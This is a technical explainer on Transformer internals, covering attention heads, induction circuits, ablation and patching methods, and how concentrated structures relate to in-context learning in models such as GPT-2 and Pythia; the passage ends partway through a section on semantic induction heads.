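# Induction heads, function vectors and high-norm tokens: concentrated structures in Transformers and their part in in-context learning

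## Background: attention heads, in-context learning and three kinds of concentration

A Transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of items in parallel and lets each item draw on the others through an operation called attention. Most current large language models use this design, as do many vision models. Training sets the network's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, but nobody specifies in advance what the individual parts will do. Even so, researchers who study the insides of trained Transformers keep finding the same few structures. Each is a kind of concentration, in which a few positions receive most of the attention, a few components have most of the effect on a task, or a few tokens have vectors far longer than the rest. Several of these structures are relevant to in-context learning, in which a model does better on a task because of material in the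 prompt, with no change to its weights.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. A vision model does much the same with small patches of an image. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (96 in OpenAI's GPT-3). Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the vector at each position separately.

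Each block computes an update and adds it to the vector it reads, so the vector at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything earlier blocks have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and compares it to a communication channel. The stream does no processing of its own; each layer reads what earlier layers wrote to it. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at each position into one score (a logit) per vocabulary item, and these scores determine the probabilities for the next token.

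### What one attention head computes

An attention block contains several heads that run in parallel. GPT-2 small, a common test model, has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers. Each head uses matrix multiplication to compute three short vectors from the residual stream at every position: a query, a key and a value. The query at one position and the key at another determine how well the two positions match, and the value is the content the head can move. For position $i$, the head proceeds as follows.

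1. It takes the dot product of the query $q_i$ with each key $k_j$ and divides by the square root of the vectors' length in numbers, $d$, which gives a score $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$. In most language models, positions after $i$ get a score of minus infinity, so that no information flows backwards from later text.
2. It turns the scores into attention weights with the softmax function, $\alpha_{ij} = e^{s_{ij}} / \sum_k e^{s_{ik}}$. Every weight lies between 0 and 1, and the weights of one position sum to 1.
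3. It forms the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$, multiplies it by an output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at position $i$.

Descriptions of the Transformer usually have the attention block finish by stacking the outputs of all its heads and multiplying the stack by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues point out that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's output by its own slice of that matrix and adding up the results. Because the block's output is a sum over heads, it makes sense to ask what a single head contributes.

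They also separate a head into two parts. The query-key circuit, the product of the query and key matrices, determines which positions the head attends to. The value-output circuit, the product of the value and output matrices, determines what the head writes when it attends to them. Given the attention weights, a position's contribution depends only on the value-output circuit. If one runs a model without feed-forward blocks, stores its attention patterns, and runs it again with those patterns frozen, the logits become a linear function of the input tokens.

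This separation causes errors that Elhage and colleagues frequently observed in one-layer models. A head may attend from "in" or "at" back to an earlier "keep" and then raise the probability of both "mind" and "bay", which helps with "keep in mind" and "keep at bay". But what the head writes cannot depend on which word it attends from, so it also raises the probability of "keep in bay" and "keep at mind".

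### How concentrated attention can get

Suppose one position's score exceeds the scores of all its rivals by a lead $\Delta$, and the rivals tie. With $T$ positions in total, the leading position gets the weight

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{1 + (T-1)\,e^{-\Delta}},$$

an expression that Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, use to analyse how attention narrows during training. With no lead at all, the weight is simply $1/T$. A lead of 5 makes the leader's exponentiated score about 148 times that of any rival. Against four rivals it gets 148/152, or 0.97. Against 1,000 rivals the same lead yields 148/1,148, or 0.13, and the rivals, each of them negligible, take the remaining 0.87 between them. Getting back to 0.97 would take a lead of about 10.5. The lead that a head needs grows with the logarithm of the number of tokens, as *Long-Context Generalization with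 Sparse Attention* (2025) derives.

A lead of 5 is a realistic figure. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, fed a code file of about 4,000 tokens to two of Google's Gemma models and measured the gap between the highest and lowest score in each head. The gap averaged 5.69 in the smaller model and 5.82 in the larger. With a gap of 5.69, a head can give any one of 4,000 positions a weight of at most about 0.07. The gap varies widely between heads, though, and the largest in the smaller model, 14.78, would allow a weight close to 1. The paper also proves that if scores stay within fixed bounds, every weight must shrink in proportion to $1/T$ as the input grows.

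In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to name the relevant document in a collection placed in its prompt. As the collection grew towards 10,000 documents (about a million tokens), the relevant document's share of one layer's attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. Individual heads still gave that document the top score more often than the model named it, so a head can locate the right position and still pass on very little from it.

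Because its weights must sum to 1, a head also cannot attend to nothing. Even when no position is useful, it must distribute a full unit of attention, and if the scores tie, it writes the average of all the values. It can write almost nothing only if the weighted values sum to nearly zero, for instance because most of the weight falls on a position with a very short value vector. This constraint will matter for attention sinks, which are positions that receive heavy attention largely regardless of their content. Some designs avoid this constraint. For example, Gollapudi and colleagues mention that OpenAI's gpt-oss has a null-attention mechanism to absorb unused weight.

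A large attention weight need not mean a large contribution to the output. *Contribution Weights* (Cunningham and Muça Cirone, 2026) expresses a position's contribution as the product of its attention weight, the relative length of its value vector after multiplication by the output matrix, and the cosine of the angle between that vector and the output. In Llama-3.1-8B, the attention weight alone accounted for about 45% of the variance in contributions from tokens after the first, but only 8% in those from the first token.

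The usual single-number summary of concentration is attention entropy, which *Stabilizing Transformer Training by Preventing Attention Entropy Collapse* (2023) defines for position $i$ as $-\sum_j \alpha_{ij} \log \alpha_{ij}$. It is 0 when one position has all the weight and $\log T$ when the weight is spread equally over all $T$ positions. In the example above, the entropy is 0.16 with four rivals, where the maximum is 1.61, and 6.40 with 1,000 rivals, where the maximum is 6.91. Dividing by the maximum makes inputs of different lengths comparable, and gives 0.10 and 0.93 here. Low entropy means that attention is concentrated on few positions, but those positions may be far away. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) reports tokens with low normalised entropy whose attention goes to distant parts of the context.

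### Two measures of in-context learning

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes two ways researchers use the term in-context learning. One is few-shot learning, in which the prompt holds several worked examples of a task, such as English words with their French translations, followed by a new input. Few-shot accuracy is the share of new inputs that the model completes correctly. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025), for example, uses ten worked examples per prompt and averages the accuracy over 19 language tasks.

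In-context learning in the broader sense does not require a task. Tokens late in a text are easier to predict than early ones because the model has more context to use. A model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave that token. Olsson and colleagues compared the loss at the 50th token with the loss at the 500th, averaged over many texts, and called the result an "in-context learning score". Yin and Steinhardt reversed its sign, so that higher means better, and named it the token-loss difference. In Olsson and colleagues' models, the token-loss difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (units of the natural logarithm) early in training. At 0.4 nats, the geometric mean of the probability given to the correct token is about one and a half times as high at the 500th token as at the 50th.

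Both measures miss some changes in a model's predictions. The token-loss difference is relative, so it can stay constant for the rest of training while predictions at both positions improve, as Olsson and colleagues note. Few-shot accuracy records only whether the top answer is right, so it can miss a loss of confidence, and it cannot fall further once a model fails every item. Yin and Steinhardt found that removing the same heads can affect the two measures very differently. A claim about "in-context learning" is therefore hard to assess without knowing which measure the experimenter used.

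### Ablation and patching

The jump in the token-loss difference coincides with the appearance of induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. This suggests that induction heads cause the jump, but Olsson and colleagues note that the model may be learning to combine layers in general at that stage, which would make induction heads and other mechanisms possible at the same time. The jump could then come from those other mechanisms. Researchers intervene on the network to distinguish between these explanations.

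Ablation replaces a component's output with something uninformative and records what the model then does worse. Zero ablation substitutes a vector of zeros, while mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a set of reference prompts. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference by splitting a head's output into a constant part and a part that varies with the prompt. Mean ablation removes only the varying part, whereas zero ablation removes both. A head that writes the same vector on every prompt could therefore appear important under zero ablation and unimportant under mean ablation. Yin and Steinhardt chose mean ablation because zero has no special meaning inside the network and may put later layers in a state that never occurs in normal operation.

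Patching is more selective. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with two prompts, "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and stores its activations, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one chosen activation with the stored one. If the output shifts from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carries information about the landmark. Everything the prompts share, such as the language and the type of question, stays constant, so patching does not detect components that handle only those things.

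Copying an activation from a corrupted prompt into a normal run tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour, while copying in the other direction tests whether the component is sufficient to restore it. The two tests can give different results when either of two heads can do the same job. Disabling one head then changes little, so it looks unnecessary even though it can do the job alone. Heimersheim and Nanda describe such backup heads in real models, where they usually compensate only partially. A small ablation effect is therefore weaker evidence than a large one.

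Large effects also need checking. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited existing code that zeroed a slice of the attention block's output after the output matrix had already mixed the heads. On a copying task in GPT-2 small, the effects it measured were almost uncorrelated with those of a correct ablation (r = 0.057), and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. With the correct method, removing each of the top five heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 0.412 nats on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads. However, the evidence that these heads served copying in particular was weak, and it became weaker in a larger run. Patching can also mislead, because a patch can change behaviour by activating a pathway that the model was not using, a problem that *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block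 Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026) recounts from earlier work.

### Three kinds of concentration

| What is concentrated | Where | Structures | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | A few positions | Induction heads, attention sinks | Attention weights, entropy |
| Causal effect | A few heads | Function vectors | Ablation, patching |
| Vector length | A few tokens | High-norm tokens, massive activations | Length of the vector in the residual stream |

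*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of the second row. It reports that removing five selected heads from Llama-3.1-8B cut performance on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation. Removing five random heads cut it by about 6%.

None of the three kinds of concentration implies another. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a Transformer for tabular data, found two first-layer heads with nearly the same low entropy, about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, and concluded that a head can attend selectively without the prediction depending on it. A function vector is the sum of the average outputs of a few heads, and adding it to another prompt can trigger a task. Researchers use patching to select those heads by their effect on the answer, regardless of where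 they attend. Function vectors therefore belong with concentrated causal effect, and not every structure in the table is an attention pattern.

Vector length is a separate matter. Many Transformers rescale each vector to a standard length before a head reads it, so length alone does not make a token receive more attention. Any link between length and attention must depend on the vector's direction. Cunningham and Muça Cirone cite earlier findings that sink tokens in language models tend to have very long vectors in the residual stream and unusually short value vectors. The same token can therefore stand out in two of the three ways, by receiving much attention and by having a long vector, while adding little content to the heads' output.

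## Induction heads: how two attention layers continue a repeated sequence

An induction head is an attention head that attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the model more likely to predict that token next. It depends on information that another head has written in an earlier layer. Elhage and colleagues discovered induction heads in small models with two attention layers and no feed-forward blocks, and worked out from the weights how the two heads operate together.

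### The circuit on a short example

The table shows what the residual stream holds at each position for the text "the cat sat. the". We assume that the model reads this text as five tokens after a start marker, a special token that opens every input.

| Position | Token | After layer 1 | Added by the induction head in layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start marker | start marker | almost nothing |
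| 1 | the | "the", preceded by the start marker | almost nothing |
| 2 | cat | "cat", preceded by "the" | almost nothing |
| 3 | sat | "sat", preceded by "cat" | almost nothing |
| 4 | . | ".", preceded by "sat" | almost nothing |
| 5 | the | "the", preceded by "." | "cat" as the next token |

Layer 1 contains a previous-token head, which at each position attends mostly to the position just before and writes that earlier token's identity into the current position. The residual stream has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and a head typically reads and writes only 64 or 128, so the earlier token's identity can occupy different directions from the current token's and need not overwrite it.

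The induction head in layer 2 computes its query from the current token and its keys from the predecessor entries. At position 5, the query represents "the". Only position 2 has "the" as its predecessor, so only its key matches. If the match gives position 2 a score lead of 5 over the other five visible positions, it receives an attention weight of 0.97. The value at position 2 comes from the token itself, "cat". The head writes this information to position 5, where the final matrix converts it into a higher logit for "cat".

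If the model then outputs "cat", the new query matches the key at position 3, and the head promotes "sat". The circuit can reproduce a long passage this way, one token at a time. At positions 1 to 4, the current token has no earlier occurrence, so the head attends to the start marker. The value vector there is short, so the head adds almost nothing.

This procedure doesn't depend on what the tokens mean or how often they occur together in ordinary text. Elhage and colleagues tested this by giving their model a sequence of randomly chosen tokens, repeated three times. The induction heads still attended to the right positions, although such a text could never have been in the model's training data.

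The current token may have occurred several times before. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) defines the task so that only the most recent of these occurrences counts, but a head that matches on the token alone gives them all equal weight. If "the" has appeared three times before, followed twice by "cat" and once by "dog", the head writes a mixture of two parts "cat" to one part "dog". This mixture is an estimate, based on the prompt, of how often each token follows "the".

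A longer match reduces the ambiguity. Elhage and colleagues mention two-layer models with a head that attends slightly further back than the previous token, presumably so that an induction head can compare more than one token. In the general case, the head must match the last $k$ tokens. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) proves that two layers are enough for every $k$. An earlier construction used three layers with one head each.

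### Composition through keys

The key at position 2 matches "the" even though the token there is "cat", and a short calculation shows how. Let $e_j$ be the embedding of the token at position $j$. If the previous-token head puts all of its weight on the preceding position, then after layer 1 the stream at position $j$ holds

$$x_j = e_j + W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, e_{j-1},$$

where $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ is that head's value-output matrix. Let $W_{QK}$ be the query-key matrix of the induction head, and let its query at position $i$ come from the current token alone. Leaving out the constant divisor, the score that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

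$$s_{ij} = e_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_j \;+\; e_i^\top W_{QK} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, e_{j-1}.$$

The first term compares the current token with the token at $j$, and the second compares it with the token before $j$. In an induction head the second term dominates, and the product $W_{QK} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ gives a high score when the current token matches the token before $j$. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because the output of one head enters the keys of another. An earlier head can also feed a later head's queries (Q-composition) or its values (V-composition). Q- and K-composition change where the later head attends, while V-composition changes what it moves and makes the two heads behave like a single head with a combined attention pattern.

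*How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) proves that two attention layers with one head each, and no feed-forward blocks, can implement the basic induction head. In its construction, the first layer uses only the distance between positions, and the second uses only the content of the tokens.

Elhage and colleagues measured which kinds of composition a trained two-layer model uses by multiplying the relevant matrices of each pair of heads and comparing the size of the product with the sizes of its factors. They reported substantial K-composition between one previous-token head and several second-layer heads, and no other notable composition. They later found a programming error in this measurement. In the corrected results, the previous-token head has the same role, but two of the induction heads also draw on a head that attends to the last several tokens, so even this small model differs somewhat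 from the minimal circuit.

A separate experiment supports their view that V-composition matters little there. They froze all attention patterns and removed every path that ran through the values of two heads in succession, and the model's loss rose only slightly. The experiment does not measure the importance of K-composition, because the frozen patterns preserved its effects.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) tests the division of labour between layers in another small two-layer model, which had learned an in-context task with 99.99% accuracy. Removing the first-layer heads' direct contribution to the output, while keeping the second layer's attention patterns and values unchanged, lowered accuracy by 0.01 percentage points. This indicates that, by the end of training, the first layer contributed to the task almost entirely through the second.

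### Testing the weights for matching and copying

If this account is correct, the weights of an induction head should have two properties. Its value-output circuit should copy, so that attending to a token raises that token's logit. Its query-key circuit, composed with the previous-token head, should match identical tokens.

The first prediction concerns the matrix $M = W_U W_{OV} W_E$, in which $W_E$ turns tokens into embeddings and $W_U$ turns the residual stream into logits. Each entry gives the change in one token's logit when the head attends fully to another token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, the matrix has about 2.5 billion entries, too many to inspect one by one, so Elhage and colleagues summarise it by its eigenvalues. If $Mv = \lambda v$ for a real $\lambda > 0$, then $v$ describes a weighted group of tokens that raises its own logits. The group may be as narrow as the different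 capitalisations of one word or as broad as all plural nouns. A copying matrix should have mostly positive eigenvalues, whereas a random matrix has positive and negative ones in equal numbers, as well as many complex ones.

Mostly positive eigenvalues are strong evidence of copying but not proof. For a vocabulary of two tokens, consider

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 4 \\ -2 & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 3, both positive, yet attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1 (first column). A matrix's eigenvalues always add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, here 4, so positive eigenvalues guarantee copying on average but not for every token. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and note that the test's results matched their manual inspection of the weights.

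All the induction heads in the researchers' two-layer model had strongly positive eigenvalues for both copying and matching. The researchers had first noticed these heads because of their large K-composition, but the matching test still adds evidence. The theory of the circuit predicts positive eigenvalues, while a large product of matrices could just as well have had negative or mixed ones.

The copying test alone does not single out induction heads. In a one-layer model, 10 of the 12 heads passed it.

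### The behavioural definition and the induction score

Weights are much harder to analyse in large models with feed-forward blocks. Olsson and colleagues, who argue that induction heads account for most in-context learning, therefore define them by what they do on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head must show two properties:

- Prefix matching: the head attends to earlier tokens that came directly after the current token, or after the current and other recent tokens.
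- Copying: the head's output raises the logit of the token it attends to.

The name refers to inductive reasoning, in which one infers from "A was followed by B" that the next A will also be followed by B. The definition includes neither a previous-token head nor K-composition, so whether a head that meets it uses the circuit described above has to be tested separately.

The induction score turns prefix matching into a number. Let the model read $N$ random tokens followed by an exact copy of them, and let $a_{i,j}$ be the attention weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$. The score of a head is

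$$I = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{t=1}^{N-1} a_{N+t,\;t+1},$$

where $t$ counts positions within the second copy.

With $N = 50$, the second copy begins at position 51. Position 60 (the term with $t = 10$) holds the same token as position 10, so the correct target is position 11. The formula averages the attention weight on the correct target over positions 51 to 99. A head that always attends fully to the target scores 1, while one that spreads its attention evenly over all visible positions scores about 0.014 with $N = 50$ and 0.0007 with $N = 1{,}000$.

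The score covers only the first half of the definition. A head that attends to the correct position would score high even if it wrote something other than the token there.

### Why one layer is not enough

In a model with a single attention layer, the key at each position depends only on the token there and its place in the sequence, because no earlier layer has added information about what came before. When the model reads the second "the" in the example, it can favour "cat" as a plausible word after "the" in general, but not because "cat" followed "the" earlier in this text.

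One-layer models still copy, but more crudely. Their heads raise the probability of an earlier token wherever general statistics make it a plausible continuation. Elhage and colleagues describe one case that resembles induction. Some names are a single token after a space but split in two otherwise, so "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph becomes "R" and "alph". Certain heads attend from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and predict "alph". This works because the link between the fragments and the full name is the same in every text, so the weights can store it.

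Sanford and colleagues prove a limit on what any single layer can do. Let $h$ be the number of heads, $m$ the embedding dimension and $p$ the number of bits with which the layer represents each number. If a one-layer Transformer solves the induction task on all sequences of length $n$, then

$$h\,m\,p \ge c\,n$$

for some constant $c > 0$. The required size grows in proportion to the length of the input, even when the vocabulary has only three symbols. Two layers can solve the task with a fixed number of heads and a fixed dimension, and with a precision that grows only as the logarithm of $n$, provided that the vocabulary is no larger than $n$.

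The proof turns the layer into a message between two people. Alice has a list of $k$ bits, $f_1, \dots, f_k$. Bob has a number $i^*$ and must name the bit $f_{i^*}$ after receiving one message from Alice. Because Alice does not know $i^*$, her message must contain at least $k$ bits. Now consider the sequence

$$e_1, f_1, e_2, f_2, \dots, e_k, f_k, ?$$

in which $e_{i^*}$ is a question mark and every other $e_i$ is 0. The final question mark has occurred once before, just ahead of $f_{i^*}$, so the correct continuation is exactly the bit that Bob needs.

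At the last position, each head outputs a weighted average of values. The terms from Alice's bits do not depend on the symbols that precede them, so she can add them up without knowing $i^*$. For each head, she sends Bob the weighted average over her positions, a vector of $m$ numbers, and one more number for their total weight. Bob adds the terms from his positions to get the layer's output. The message takes about $hmp$ bits and must be at least $k = (n-1)/2$ bits long, which gives the bound. A feed-forward block after the attention step would not help, since the proof allows any function to convert the heads' output into an answer.

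The theorem describes how the required size grows, but it is less informative about models of ordinary size. A single layer with the dimensions of GPT-2 small has 12 heads and an embedding dimension of 768. With 16-bit numbers, $hmp$ is about 147,000, while the model accepts at most 1,024 tokens. Unless the constant is large, the bound does not rule out such a layer solving the task at that length. The layer would have to encode the whole sequence in its output so that the answer could be extracted afterwards, and training may never find that solution. Sanford and colleagues cite experiments by Bietti and others, who had difficulty training one-layer models on an induction task but succeeded with two layers.

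The limit also applies to tasks other than copying. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) reports that, by similar arguments, small one-layer Transformers cannot recognise correctly nested brackets.

### Redundancy in trained language models

If induction depends on both parts of the two-layer circuit, removing either one should eliminate it. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, tested this in GPT-2 small and several other models by giving each one 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. The induction gain is the average loss on the first block minus the average loss on the second. In the intact GPT-2 small it was 12.40 nats, so the typical probability of the correct token was about 240,000 times higher in the second block.

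Five heads in layers 5 to 7 (counting from 0) had the highest induction scores. Wang replaced their outputs with averages, which removed 60.8% of the gain. Doing the same to random sets of five heads from the same layers removed a median of 0.5% of the gain. After the five highest-scoring heads were averaged, the remaining gain of almost 4.9 nats still made the correct token about 130 times as likely as in the first block.

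To find the rest of the machinery, Wang used the composition measure of Elhage and colleagues on every pair of heads in the model, without choosing a behaviour in advance. For an earlier head that writes with matrix $W$ and a later one that reads with matrix $R$, the measure is

$$C = \frac{\lVert RW \rVert_F}{\lVert R \rVert_F \, \lVert W \rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Pairs with random orientation have an average $C^2$ of $1/d$, where $d$ is the dimension of the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, 55% of head pairs had significantly more K-composition than this and 34% had significantly less. Composition is therefore not confined to induction, as it nearly was in the two-layer model.

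The expected circuit still stood out. A previous-token head in layer 4 had the strongest K-composition with each of the five induction heads. A standard clustering algorithm, applied to the strongest links between heads, also placed all five induction heads in one community of 30 heads. Removing parts of this community gave the following results.

| Heads removed from GPT-2 small | Number | Share of induction gain lost |
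|---|---|---|
| The five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% |
| The previous-token head | 1 | 1.9% |
| The other community heads | 24 | 13.5% |
| All community heads except the five | 25 | 72.9% |
| The whole community | 30 | 94.7% |

Removing the previous-token head alone has little effect, contrary to what the minimal circuit would suggest. Removing it together with the other 24 heads causes a 72.9% drop, far more than the combined 15.4% from removing the head and the other 24 separately. Components that can replace each other produce this pattern. The five induction heads were left in place, so much of the drop probably came from losing the information they read. Several heads can probably supply the identity of the preceding token, but the ablation does not show which ones.

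The five induction heads and the other 25 show the opposite pattern. The two groups' separate effects add up to 133.7%, more than the whole community's 94.7%. This would happen if the two groups carried out successive steps of one process, because the process stops when either step is missing. GPT-2 small therefore seems to keep the two-step design, with spare heads for at least one of the steps.

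Wang repeated the experiment in five other models. The last column below shows the effect of removing the same number of randomly chosen heads from outside the community.

| Model | Heads in community | Five induction heads | Whole community | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 30 of 144 | 60.8% | 94.7% | 2.4% |
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 23.9% |
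| Pythia-160m | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 2.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 63.5% |

Values above 100% mean that the model predicted the second block worse than the first. The two larger GPT-2 models do almost as well without their five highest-scoring heads. A high induction score therefore shows that a head attends to the right place, but not that the model depends on that head.

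The evidence for a compact community of heads is good in GPT-2 small and medium and weaker in other models. In Pythia-2.8B, the community comprises 43% of all heads, so its importance is little evidence of concentration. Removing random heads eliminates most of GPT-Neo's induction gain, and Wang treats that model as a caveat.

Feed-forward blocks also contribute, but their contribution is spread across many individual units, called neurons. Wang ranked these neurons by how strongly their outputs align with what the five induction heads read. In GPT-2 small, removing the top 100 reduced the gain by less than 1%. Removing the top 1,000, or 2.7% of all neurons, reduced it by 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for random neurons from the same layers.

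Another of Wang's experiments found a more extreme concentration, but the result is harder to interpret. He used the weights to select two directions of the residual stream, favouring those that carry information about position, and deleted them at every layer. In six models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, this removed 82% to 96% of the induction gain, while deleting two random directions removed at most 3%. Deleting the selected directions also raised the loss on ordinary text, by 1.3 nats in GPT-2 large and by 8 nats or more in the three Pythia models. An increase of 8 nats divides the typical probability of the correct token by about 3,000. In the Pythia models, at least, the deletion ruined language modelling in general, so induction would be expected to collapse too.

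### Induction heads and the order of recall

Psychologists study memory by asking people to recall a list of words in any order. After recalling one word, people tend to continue with one of its neighbours in the list, most often the next word but sometimes the previous one. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, adapted this procedure to language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They presented 500 common words in random order, repeated a word from the middle of the list, and recorded each listed word's probability of being the next token. Averaging over 5,000 random orders cancelled out associations of meaning, such as between "blue" and "sky".

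An induction head should favour the word at lag +1, the one directly after the first occurrence of the repeated word. Several models showed a peak there and an almost flat distribution elsewhere, without the human tendency to go back to the word before that occurrence. The base version of Mistral instead peaked at lag 0, repeating the word it had just read. After instruction tuning (further training to follow users' requests), its peak moved to lag +1.

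Bajaj and colleagues then silenced up to 300 heads, starting with those that had the highest induction scores, and compared the effect with silencing random heads from outside the top 300. The next table shows the probability of the lag +1 word in the base models.

| Model | Intact | 100 induction heads silenced | 100 random heads silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9b | 0.0713 | 0.0021 | 0.0048 |
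| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0017 | 0.0003 | 0.0027 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0010 | 0.0009 | 0.0093 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0006 | 0.0001 | 0.0009 |

Silencing induction heads lowered the probability in every case, though only slightly in Llama. Silencing random heads raised it in three of the four. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that some of the other heads normally make the model less likely to continue the sequence. In Llama and base Mistral, silencing induction heads also raised the probability at lag 0, so the models shifted from continuing the list towards repeating the current word.

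The probabilities are small. A model that divided all its probability evenly among the 500 words would give each 0.002, and of the intact models, only Gemma clearly exceeds that. A single repeated word is evidently a weak cue for these models. In Gemma, silencing 100 random heads did nearly as much damage as silencing 100 induction heads. The difference was clearer with 30 heads silenced, when the probability was 0.002 without the induction heads and 0.022 without the random ones. With 20 silenced, it was still about 0.05 in both conditions. Gemma could therefore lose its 20 highest-scoring heads with little effect before the preference collapsed, much as Wang's results on redundancy would suggest.

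Restricting the ablation to the upper or lower half of the layers weakened the effect, which suggests that induction heads occur throughout the depth of these models. Making the selected heads attend equally to all positions, a milder intervention, also produced a smaller reduction.

However, the induction scores in this study are hard to reconcile with a specialised minority of induction heads. On a sequence of 1,000 tokens followed by its copy, the average score over all heads ranged from 0.26 in Qwen to 0.54 in base Mistral. Taken at face value, this means the average head gave between a quarter and a half of its attention to one correct position among more than a thousand. In Llama the scores also varied little between heads, so ranking heads by score may separate induction heads from the rest less sharply than the labels imply.

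A second task gave the models a much stronger cue. Each prompt contained ten lists of 14 letters, each followed by a copy except the last, which the model had to copy itself. The intact instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Qwen moved from one letter to the correct next one with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.97. Removing 50 induction heads lowered the probability for Llama to 0.28, compared with 0.90 when 50 random heads were removed. For Qwen, removing 50 induction heads lowered it to 0, while removing 50 random heads had no effect.

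Silencing induction heads did not always do more damage than silencing random heads. In the base version of Llama, silencing 25 random heads reduced the probability to 0.46, slightly below the 0.54 that remained after silencing 25 induction heads. With 100 random heads silenced, the instruction-tuned Qwen failed completely as well. Ordered copying in these models depends more on heads with high induction scores than on others, but silencing many heads also removes much else that the task requires.

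## Heads that match meanings or patterns instead of exact tokens

A head that copies exact tokens can only promote tokens already in the prompt, but a model that translates "chiens" must produce "dogs", which may not have appeared yet. A word and its translation can also differ in length. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a French phrase for potatoes that takes four tokens, while the English word takes two, so a head that advances one token at a time would end up at the wrong token.

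Classification is difficult for another reason. Suppose the prompt contains lines such as "April frog: 0" and "purple frog: 2" and ends with "March fish:". The possible labels are all in the prompt, but each follows a colon. A head that matches only the colon promotes every earlier label in proportion to its frequency, so it cannot pick the right one.

Researchers have proposed several kinds of heads that match something other than the exact token. The evidence for them varies a good deal.

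### Induction heads that also match loosely

Olsson and colleagues searched a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters for heads that copy random sequences and also follow a more abstract rule, [A\*][B\*] … [A] → [B], where A\* and B\* resemble A and B but need not be identical to them.

One of these heads helps with translation. Given the same sentence in English, French and German, it attends to the earlier word whose meaning should come next, and its attention jumps back and forth where the word orders differ. It scores 0.85 for prefix matching on random tokens but only 0.20 for copying, compared with a copying score of 0.89 for a head that copies literally. Even when it attends to the right word, it does not always directly raise the logit of the translation. Olsson and colleagues guess that later layers process its output further.

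Another head handles the classification prompt above, in which each line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit, and the label depends on the pairing. This head gives about 65% of its attention from the colon to the correct earlier positions. Attention spread evenly over the earlier lines would give them about 25%, because the four categories are equally likely.

If earlier layers represent an English word and its French translation by similar vectors, an induction head could use the same query-key matrix to match both identical tokens and translations. Olsson and colleagues offer this as one possible explanation, but they could not reverse-engineer the heads in a model with feed-forward blocks, and they call their examples anecdotal. Attention patterns and direct effects on logits also do not show how much worse the model would translate or classify without these heads.

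### Heads that link related words

Ren, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning*, looked for heads that attend to one word of a related pair and promote the other. Such a head might attend to "pen" and raise the logit of "writing". They examined the 384 heads of InternLM2-1.8B on 1,000 paragraphs with annotated relations such as "part of" and "used for". For these relations they replaced the entities with single capital letters, so a head had to take the relation from the text rather than from the words' usual meanings.

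Their measure, the relation index, covers only cases in which a head gives the first word of a pair more than 2.2 times the weight of any other position. They convert the head's output into token probabilities and consider the tokens that have already occurred in the text. Let $q_k$ be the amount by which the probability of token $k$ exceeds the average over these tokens, or zero if it falls short. For the related word $o$, the index is

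$$a = \frac{q_o}{\sum_k q_k},$$

the share of the total boost that goes to the related word. If that word gains 0.03 and all the others together gain 0.07, the index is 0.3.

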